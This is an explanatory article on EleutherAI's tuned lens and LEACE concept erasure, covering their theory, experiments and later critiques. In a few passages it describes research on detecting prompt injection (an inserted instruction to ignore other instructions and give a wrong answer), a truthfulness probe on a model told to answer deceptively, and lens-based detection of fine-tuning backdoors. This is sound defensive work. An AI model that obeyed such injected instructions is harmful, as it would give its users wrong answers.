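# The Tuned Lens and LEACE: Stella Biderman's Co-authored Interpretability Work at EleutherAI

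## Who built the tuned lens and LEACE, and what problems were they meant to solve?

The tuned lens and LEACE are tools for studying the inside of a language model, an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The tuned lens uses the numbers from a half-finished computation to guess the next word, without changing those numbers. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, edits the numbers so that no linear classifier (one that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results) can detect a chosen concept in them.

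Both appeared in 2023 in papers led by Nora Belrose. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research institute EleutherAI, co-authored both.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". A competent model should continue with "are" and not "is", because the subject is the keys.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 entries or more. This prompt becomes about five tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take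 a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is a fairly typical size, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state going into layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, a hidden state halfway through the model is already a partial sum of the final one, so it is reasonable to expect that it can be decoded into something sensible.

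In the example, the model predicts the next word from the last position, "cabinet", which is singular. Attention runs only backwards, so this is the only position with access to the whole prompt. For the model to predict "are", some layer has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the "cabinet" position.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The model does this only after the last layer, so a 32-layer model never turns the 31 earlier hidden states at the last position into token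 probabilities. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the unembedding to those earlier states too. The tuned lens does the same, but first adds a learned correction for each layer.

That correction, like LEACE, is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed offset. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software library for the method, the method uses an affine map because the model's representations may be rotated, stretched or shifted between layers. The matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the offset can undo a shift. Because an affine map applies the same matrix and offset to every input, it can do little complex computation of its own.

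Training the correction requires a measure of how good a reading is. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared each reading with the model's own final prediction by means of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂[p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the finished model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, while a reading at layer 10 gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the two distributions matched. The order matters, since swapping p and q here gives 0.74 bits. The tuned lens puts the finished model's distribution first.

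### What a probe can find

Long before either tool existed, researchers used probes to look for information in hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how they run labelled text through a trained model, save the hidden states, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The labels might be, for example, "singular subject" and "plural subject". If the classifier does well on new sentences, the hidden states carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

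The tuned lens is an unusual probe because its labels are the model's own output probabilities. Most probes need a person to decide in advance what to look for and to label the data. Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, cites this restriction in its course notes as a reason for using lenses.

Researchers train a probe's classifier only after the model has been trained, using the model's hidden states. As Belinkov points out, a good score shows that those hidden states correlate with a property, but not whether the model's predictions depend on that property.

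A hidden state can encode information that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose the final hidden state has just two numbers, (a, b), where b is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. If the unembedding vector for "are" is (1, 0) and the one for "is" is (−1, 0), the two scores differ by 2a. A probe that reads b will identify plural subjects perfectly, but b has no effect on the model's choice of verb. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found something similar during the training of Pythia-6.9B, one of EleutherAI's open models. The model's hidden states encode whether the subject is singular or plural before its output expresses this. The output does so once the direction that carries the information lines up with the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors.

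A model sometimes carries information that doesn't help with its task because that information came along with something else. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and it did no better on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

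Those were small networks, but the problem also appears in larger ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the hidden state into thousands of component features and ranked them by how heavily the probe weighted them, then by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were important only for the probe flipped 6%. This is one probe on one model, and the probe's direction as a whole does affect the answers, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily do not seem to be responsible for that effect.

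Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a poor probe score doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models trained to count objects and found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, even though swapping those states changed the model's answer.

### Taking the concept out

If a model relies on some piece of information, removing that information from its hidden states should change what it does. This kind of edit is called concept erasure. It changes the hidden-state vectors so that a chosen property can no longer be predicted from them, while preserving the other information they contain.

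Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed several grammatical properties from its hidden states, one property at a time, and measured how often BERT still produced the right word. As a control they removed the same number of directions at random. Three of the properties make the point:

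| Property erased | Probe accuracy (accuracy of always guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76% (11%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The scores in the "before" column are so high because the word BERT had to produce was in its input. With the word hidden, accuracy started at around 57%, and the pattern for the first two properties was the same. Erasing part of speech cut accuracy to 33%, while erasing phrase starts lowered it by less than a point.

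A probe easily finds where phrases start, but BERT still predicts words well when that information is erased. Erasing part of speech hurts its predictions far more than random removal does, which is decent evidence that they depend on it. Across all six properties the researchers tested, probe accuracy had no reliable relation to how much erasing a property hurt BERT's predictions.

In the last row, accuracy collapses, but it falls almost as far when the same number of random directions is removed. The erasure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which left very little information of any kind. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the concept or from losing everything else. A useful eraser has to remove the concept completely while changing the vectors as little as possible. LEACE does both with a formula, at least as far as linear classifiers are concerned.

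The result of erasing information also depends on where in the model the researcher intervenes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but erasing depth from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. When the researchers later intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the same depth directions did help steer attention, so the first test had shown only that the information was unused at the place where they erased it.

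In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues give two motives for erasing concepts, which are testing what a model depends on and improving fairness. One of their test cases is a collection of short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. A classifier that predicts profession from a model's hidden states may rely on gender, guessing "nurse" more readily for women. Erasing gender first prevents a linear classifier from using it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the original model used gender. But the edit still has to be small, because a vector that has lost both gender and profession can't be used to predict profession.

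Belrose and colleagues concede that it is often vague what it means for a model to "use" a concept, so they rely on a necessary condition. If a model's output depends on a concept, the output must carry statistical information about it, and so must the hidden states from which the model computes the output. Removing all of that information would therefore remove the dependence. But LEACE removes only what linear classifiers can find, and a transformer's later layers are not linear, so they could still use information that remains.

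### Who did what

Eight people wrote the tuned-lens paper. Belrose appears under EleutherAI and FAR AI, a non-profit AI safety lab. Igor Ostrovsky, Logan Smith, Danny Halawi and Biderman appear under EleutherAI, Zach Furman under EleutherAI and Boston University, Lev McKinney under FAR AI and the University of Toronto, and Jacob Steinhardt under UC Berkeley. An earlier listing, as Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), has the same eight names in a different order, with Ostrovsky fifth instead of second.

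The clearest statement about where the work came from is in the software library, which FAR and EleutherAI describe as "originally conceived by Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman at EleutherAI" and built by researchers from both organisations. Although this description is only about the library, it is good evidence that Biderman contributed to the idea. It does not show that she alone developed the finished method or ran the paper's experiments.

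LEACE has six authors. Belrose and David Schneider-Joseph were at EleutherAI, Shauli Ravfogel at Bar-Ilan University, Ryan Cotterell at ETH Zürich and Edward Raff at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Biderman, listed last, gave both EleutherAI and Booz Allen Hamilton as affiliations. Ravfogel had also co-authored the BERT experiments above, so he already knew the older erasers well. LEACE has no equivalent of the library's note about who had the idea, and the two papers' author lists don't show which proofs or experiments were Biderman's. Both sets of results are joint work led by Belrose.

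EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023, shortly before the tuned-lens paper came out. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* named Biderman as executive director and head of research at the time. EleutherAI's *Staff* page still lists her as executive director and lists Belrose as head of the interpretability team.

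## How does the tuned lens read a model's intermediate predictions, and can the reading be trusted?

The tuned lens is a repaired logit lens. To see what needed repairing, start with the model's final scores, written in terms of the hidden state at layer l:

scores = LayerNorm[hₗ + remaining updates] · W_U

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling step and W_U the unembedding. In 2020 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher, proposed setting the remaining updates to zero:

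LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[hₗ] · W_U

The model would output the softmax of these scores if it stopped at layer l. The method needs no training, and on GPT-2 its readings move fairly steadily towards the final answer.

A model's layers seem to hold a running prediction and improve it in small steps. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B by comparing each layer's update with the direction that would reduce the model's prediction error fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least partly in that direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was slight (a cosine similarity of at most 0.05, where 1 means the same direction) but far larger than chance would give. They also deleted the layers one at a time, and only removing the first did much damage.

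### What goes wrong with the logit lens

The logit lens fails on some models. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older EleutherAI model, its readings make no sense before layer 21, even in a version that keeps the model's last layer. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers is often just the latest input token. For "The keys to the cabinet", the top reading at the last position would be "cabinet", which doesn't show which verb is coming.

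Readings that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average probability as the model does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

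The logit lens's readings can be a misleading record of how a model's prediction changes across layers, because they move in predictable directions. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move predictably, since an onlooker could make money by betting on the move. If a token gains probability between layers 10 and 30, the lens may just have given it too little probability at layer 10.

The underlying problem is that hidden states change format between layers, while the unembedding is fitted to the format of the last one. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from then on. Even without those two, the correlations among the remaining dimensions drift steadily from layer to layer and often change sharply at the last one.

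### Adding a translator

Belrose and colleagues made two changes. Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates, since those updates may be far from zero on average. So they replaced it with an offset bₗ, which they learn separately for each layer. They then added a learned matrix Aₗ to convert the layer's format into that of the final layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The pair (Aₗ, bₗ) is the translator for layer l.

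A small example shows what the translator can do. Take a hidden state of two numbers, h = (0, 2), and skip the normalisation. Suppose the unembedding takes the score for "Paris" from the first number and the score for "Rome" from the second. The logit lens then gives Paris a probability of e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12. But suppose this layer stores the two cities the other way round. A translator that swaps the coordinates turns h into (2, 0), and Paris gets 0.88. If the finished model gives Paris 0.9 and Rome 0.1, the KL divergence falls from about 1.60 nats to 0.002. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

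An offset of (2, −2) would have corrected the reading on this prompt equally well, but it fails on another prompt where h = (2, 0) and the right reading is Rome. There, the swap gives Rome a probability of 0.88, while the offset produces (4, −2) and gives Paris more than 0.99. The offset shifts every reading by the same amount, so only the matrix can correct a difference in how the layer stores information.

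Training adjusts each translator to minimise the KL divergence, averaged over many tokens of text:

minimise E[D(final output ‖ TunedLens(hₗ))]

The model stays frozen, and the translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token. Suppose a model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Training on the true text would reward the translator for finding any trace of "Canberra" in the hidden state, whether or not the model uses it, while training on the model's output rewards it for predicting "Sydney". This removes the incentive to learn facts that the model hasn't learned, though the translator can still use any pattern that happens to predict the output.

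The lens keeps the model's own unembedding, which takes much less training than learning a new one for each layer. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a translator's matrix has about 17 million entries, while each new unembedding would have about 205 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also took considerably more steps to train and often predicted worse. They started each translator as the identity matrix and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

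The tuned lenses had much lower bias than the logit lens. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, they also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a method predicts the actual next token.

A lens trained on one model also works on fine-tuned versions of that model. The researchers trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them, unchanged, with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning apparently changed little in the representations that the lens uses.

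### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

Good predictions don't settle this, any more than a probe's accuracy would. Belrose and colleagues therefore devised causal basis extraction, a search for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. They define the influence of a direction v as the average change in the lens's output when they erase it:

σ(v) = E[D(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))]

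The search finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, the researchers set the hidden state's component along it to its average over a dataset. Setting it to zero would be riskier because later layers may depend on the component as a constant. If it is always near 50, for example, zeroing it could do damage even though it carries no information about the input.

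They then erased the same directions inside the model, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, since even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

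A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model but change their predictions differently. To test this, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another randomly chosen input. They called the change in the lens's reading the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two changes in log-probabilities, giving more weight to more likely tokens. This stimulus-response alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

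The first result is stronger, and makes it unlikely that the lens relies on features irrelevant to the model, at least in a small model at that depth. Neither test shows that the model has already computed the top token in a reading.

### Uses, and how they compare with simpler methods

Belrose and colleagues used the lens to try to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips instructions into a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B nine question-answering tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then tested whether standard outlier-detection algorithms, trained only on normal prompts, could pick out the attacked ones.

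The baseline measures how far a prompt's middle-layer hidden state lies from those of normal prompts, without using a lens. It uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the usual spread in each direction. The scores below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both lens columns use local outlier factor as the detection algorithm.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Mahalanobis baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
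|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

On the remaining three tasks (MNLI, QNLI and QQP), the tuned lens and the baseline both scored 1.00. The tuned lens scored at or near 1.00 on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline matched it on all five. The lens clearly outperformed the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, so someone who just wants to detect this attack has little reason to train a lens first.

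The tuned lens can be used to measure prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. Prediction depth should be greater for harder examples, which are assumed to need more layers. The researchers compared it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each example, using 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B. With the tuned lens, the two measures correlated positively on all 11 tasks with reported results, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA. The correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight of those tasks. On QQP, the tuned lens gave a correlation of 0.59, while the logit lens gave a negative one of −0.34.

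Danny Halawi, a co-author of the tuned lens paper, had earlier found that when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, readings from earlier layers can be more accurate than the final output. The tuned lens also showed this effect in models on which the logit lens fails. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked partway through the layers and fell to chance by the last one.

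### The lens can jump to the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training objective is "correlational rather than causal", as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic put it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

One of their prompts requires the model to work out that the subject is Mars before it can answer "red". A translator is trained to match the final output, so at a middle layer it scores better by picking up signs of "red" and outputting that than by outputting "Mars". The tuned lens did this, ranking "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% depth it gave meaningless word fragments.

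For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, including arithmetic, rhyming and multi-step factual questions. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output, and they checked how high each lens ranked it. The tuned lens did worse overall than both the logit lens and their own method, the Jacobian lens. It recovered almost none of the concepts in two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a method that predicts the next token would favour that token over the concept.

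They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's hidden state. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.89, because Belrose and colleagues had tested the directions the lens depends on most, whatever they stand for, while this experiment tested the directions for particular words.

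In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's difference from the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. If a translator can extract nothing useful from a hidden state, the best way to lower its loss is to produce the model's average output every time, which an offset alone can do. An offset alone can also remove much of the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. A low divergence at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model has begun to form a prediction there.

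I think the objection succeeds against using the tuned lens as a transcript of the model's reasoning.

This objection is weaker when the lens is used to track how close the model is to its output, which is what the training target measures. In the experiment with wrong examples, the lens's mid-layer readings were more accurate than the model's output, so the lens does not always show the final answer early.

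Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey on which Biderman was a senior advisor, and add that the logit lens is correlational too. They also write that both lenses are mostly not useful for intervening on a model. That seems too strong, since removing these lenses' directions did change Sonnet 4.5's output, though only by about half as much.

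### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained translator with a measurement of cause and effect. If someone nudges hₗ by a small amount δ, the next hidden state changes by δ plus whatever change the nudge causes in the layer's update. The logit lens keeps only the δ. The Jacobian lens follows the nudge through all the remaining layers, and through attention to later positions in the text, and averages the result:

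Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The fraction is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. It shows how much each number in the final hidden state at position t′ changes when each number in the layer-l state at position t changes slightly. The average is over prompts, positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

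Averaging over many texts should keep "Mars" from being read as "red". Only some texts require the model to name the planet's colour, but across texts in general, a stronger "Mars" signal makes the model more likely to write "Mars" at some point.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though ten sequences were enough for their lens to beat the others at finding intermediate concepts. Their lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while their lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

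An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is unsurprising, since the lens is also bad at this in Sonnet 4.5. The lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which counts more against it because its average includes effects on later positions. But the test didn't cover intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Another group reproduced the Jacobian lens's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model.

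Results from a practical task are mixed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, by decoding the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. Replacing the logit lens with the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of the backdoor's target word across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but rarely improved its rank after they combined the layers, because the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the combined result in all 12 settings.

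Which lens to use depends on the question. The logit lens shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens gives the best affine prediction of the model's next output from one layer's hidden state. The Jacobian lens shows which words the hidden state tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used a tuned-lens correction to check a result in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They were looking for the attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) that let a model answer from the meaning of a passage instead of copying its words. They scored each head by how far its output pushes the residual stream towards the unembedding vector of the correct answer, and the highest scores clustered in late layers. This could have been an artefact, because early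 layers may write the same information in a format that the unembedding can't decode. When they repeated the scoring on Gemma-3-27B with the tuned-lens correction, the late-layer cluster remained.

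## How does LEACE remove a concept, and what does the removal show?

LEACE edits hidden states to meet a condition that Belrose and colleagues call linear guardedness. A linear predictor uses scores Ax + b to predict a concept's label z from a hidden state x, where A is a matrix and b is an offset. For example, z could be the gender of the person a biography describes. The hidden states linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every input the same scores. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

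### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector, so there is no need to check every predictor against every loss, which would be impossible.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss of the average prediction. Suppose a linear predictor gives scores of 1 and 3 to the two members of a class whose correct score is 0. The squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. If both members were replaced by their class mean, the predictor would give each a score of 2, and the squared error would be 4. A linear predictor therefore does at least as well on the class means as on the individual vectors. If all the classes share one mean, its output at that mean is the same for every class, which is equivalent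 to a constant guess, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

The other direction uses cross-entropy loss. If the means differ, tilting the best constant guess slightly along the difference lowers the loss.

Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the hidden state and the labels, because

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(z = j) · (E[xᵢ | z = j] − E[xᵢ])

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the hidden state, and zⱼ is 1 for examples in class j and 0 for all others. The right-hand side is zero for every i exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean. This makes erasure a linear algebra problem. If Σ_xz is the matrix of these covariances, an affine map x → Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_xz = 0.

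Equal class means can still leave a lot of information about the class. Suppose x is a single number, which is 1 or −1 in one class and 3 or −3 in the other, all equally often. Both means are zero, so x linearly guards the class, but the absolute value of x separates the classes perfectly. Even the linear rule "x is greater than 2" picks the right class 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong answers is not one. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would make a constant prediction here.

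### The smallest edit that works

Replacing every hidden state with zeros would satisfy PΣ_xz = 0 and destroy everything else. LEACE is the affine map that satisfies the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the hidden states:

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean hidden state, and W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. W⁺ undoes the whitening. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_xz, which are the directions that covary with the concept after whitening.

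For example, let x = (s + n, n), where the concept s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. **Centre.** Subtract the mean. It is zero here, so x stays as it is.
2. **Whiten.** Multiplying by W gives (2s + n, 2n − s)/√5. Both numbers now have variance 1, and their covariance is zero.
3. **Project.** The direction that covaries with s is (2, −1)/√5. The part of the whitened vector along it is s(2, −1)/√5.
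4. **Unwhiten.** Multiplying by W⁺ turns this into (s, 0).
5. **Subtract.** Taking (s, 0) away from x leaves (n, n).

The mean squared change is the average of s², which is 1.

LEACE uses the second number to determine how much of the first is noise, and leaves that noise in place. Deleting the first number, the only one that covaries with s, would instead give (0, n). The mean squared change would then be 2, because deletion removes the noise too.

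Deleting the first number is an orthogonal projection because it moves each point horizontally to the vertical axis, meeting it at a right angle. LEACE also moves each point horizontally, but only as far as the diagonal line where both numbers are equal. The point's path meets that line at a slant, so the projection is oblique. Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point on a given line. But linear guardedness fixes only the direction in which points must move, so an eraser can use a line closer to the data.

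Belrose and colleagues proved that the same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so weighting the dimensions differently doesn't change which map is best. Researchers need concept labels to fit the map, but can then apply it to new text without them.

Biderman and her co-authors compared LEACE with three older erasers. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses orthogonal projection to remove the directions that covary with the concept, as in the example above. The theorem shows that SAL also achieves linear guardedness if it removes all of these directions, which SAL's creators had not proved. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) trains a projection against a classifier trained to recover the concept.

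### Gender in biographies

The first test used BERT encodings of the short biographies labelled with profession and gender. LEACE was the only method to reduce a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

Belrose and colleagues measured bias by comparing a classifier's true-positive rates for women and men. For example, they compared the share of female nurses it correctly labeled as nurses with the same share for male nurses. They combined the gaps for all 28 professions into one root-mean-square figure.

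| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden states | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but refitting the classifier on the erased states brought back most of the gap. If erased vectors are released for others to train on, the results will probably be closer to those in the last row.

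A gap can remain because LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that equalising the overall averages conflicts with closing the gap within each profession. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear guardedness does not allow that difference. Lowering every woman's score by 0.6 removes it, but female nurses then average 0.4 and male nurses 1, so nurses' scores now differ by gender.

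He and colleagues proved that this applies to every eraser. If a two-class task is associated with a two-class concept, and the erased vectors linearly guard the concept but still carry a linear signal for the task, then the concept remains linearly detectable within at least one of the task's classes.

Erasing a concept can make a correlated one much harder to detect. In one set of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. When He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the tube from an image model's vectors, a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use a small neural network still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. With logistic regression alone, the AUROC was 0.606.

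They then changed the target, using a formula again to erase information about the tube separately within each diagnosis. The collapsed-lung probe's score recovered to 0.865, while the attacker's score barely changed, at 0.767. However, the vectors no longer hide the tube information across all patients. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis, which already reveals a lot about the tube. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them only weakly associated, this method's advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant overall.

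### Protecting the task

LEACE removes a concept regardless of how the vectors will be used. If the directions for gender and profession overlap, removing one damages the other. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) use this side effect as a measurement by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much worse a probe then predicts another.

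*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced a method, now known as SPLINCE, meant to prevent the damage. SPLINCE keeps LEACE's condition and adds a second, that the map must leave the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label unchanged. It removes the same directions as LEACE but projects onto a different subspace, which changes the vectors more.

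They tested it on the last layer of several Llama models with prompts about professions, trying to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping facts (waitresses are women). They measured the factor by which a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where a factor of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Eraser | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
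|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the effect of facts. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE made the model more sensitive to factual gender than it was originally, so a model's behaviour can change somewhat even when a covariance is preserved.

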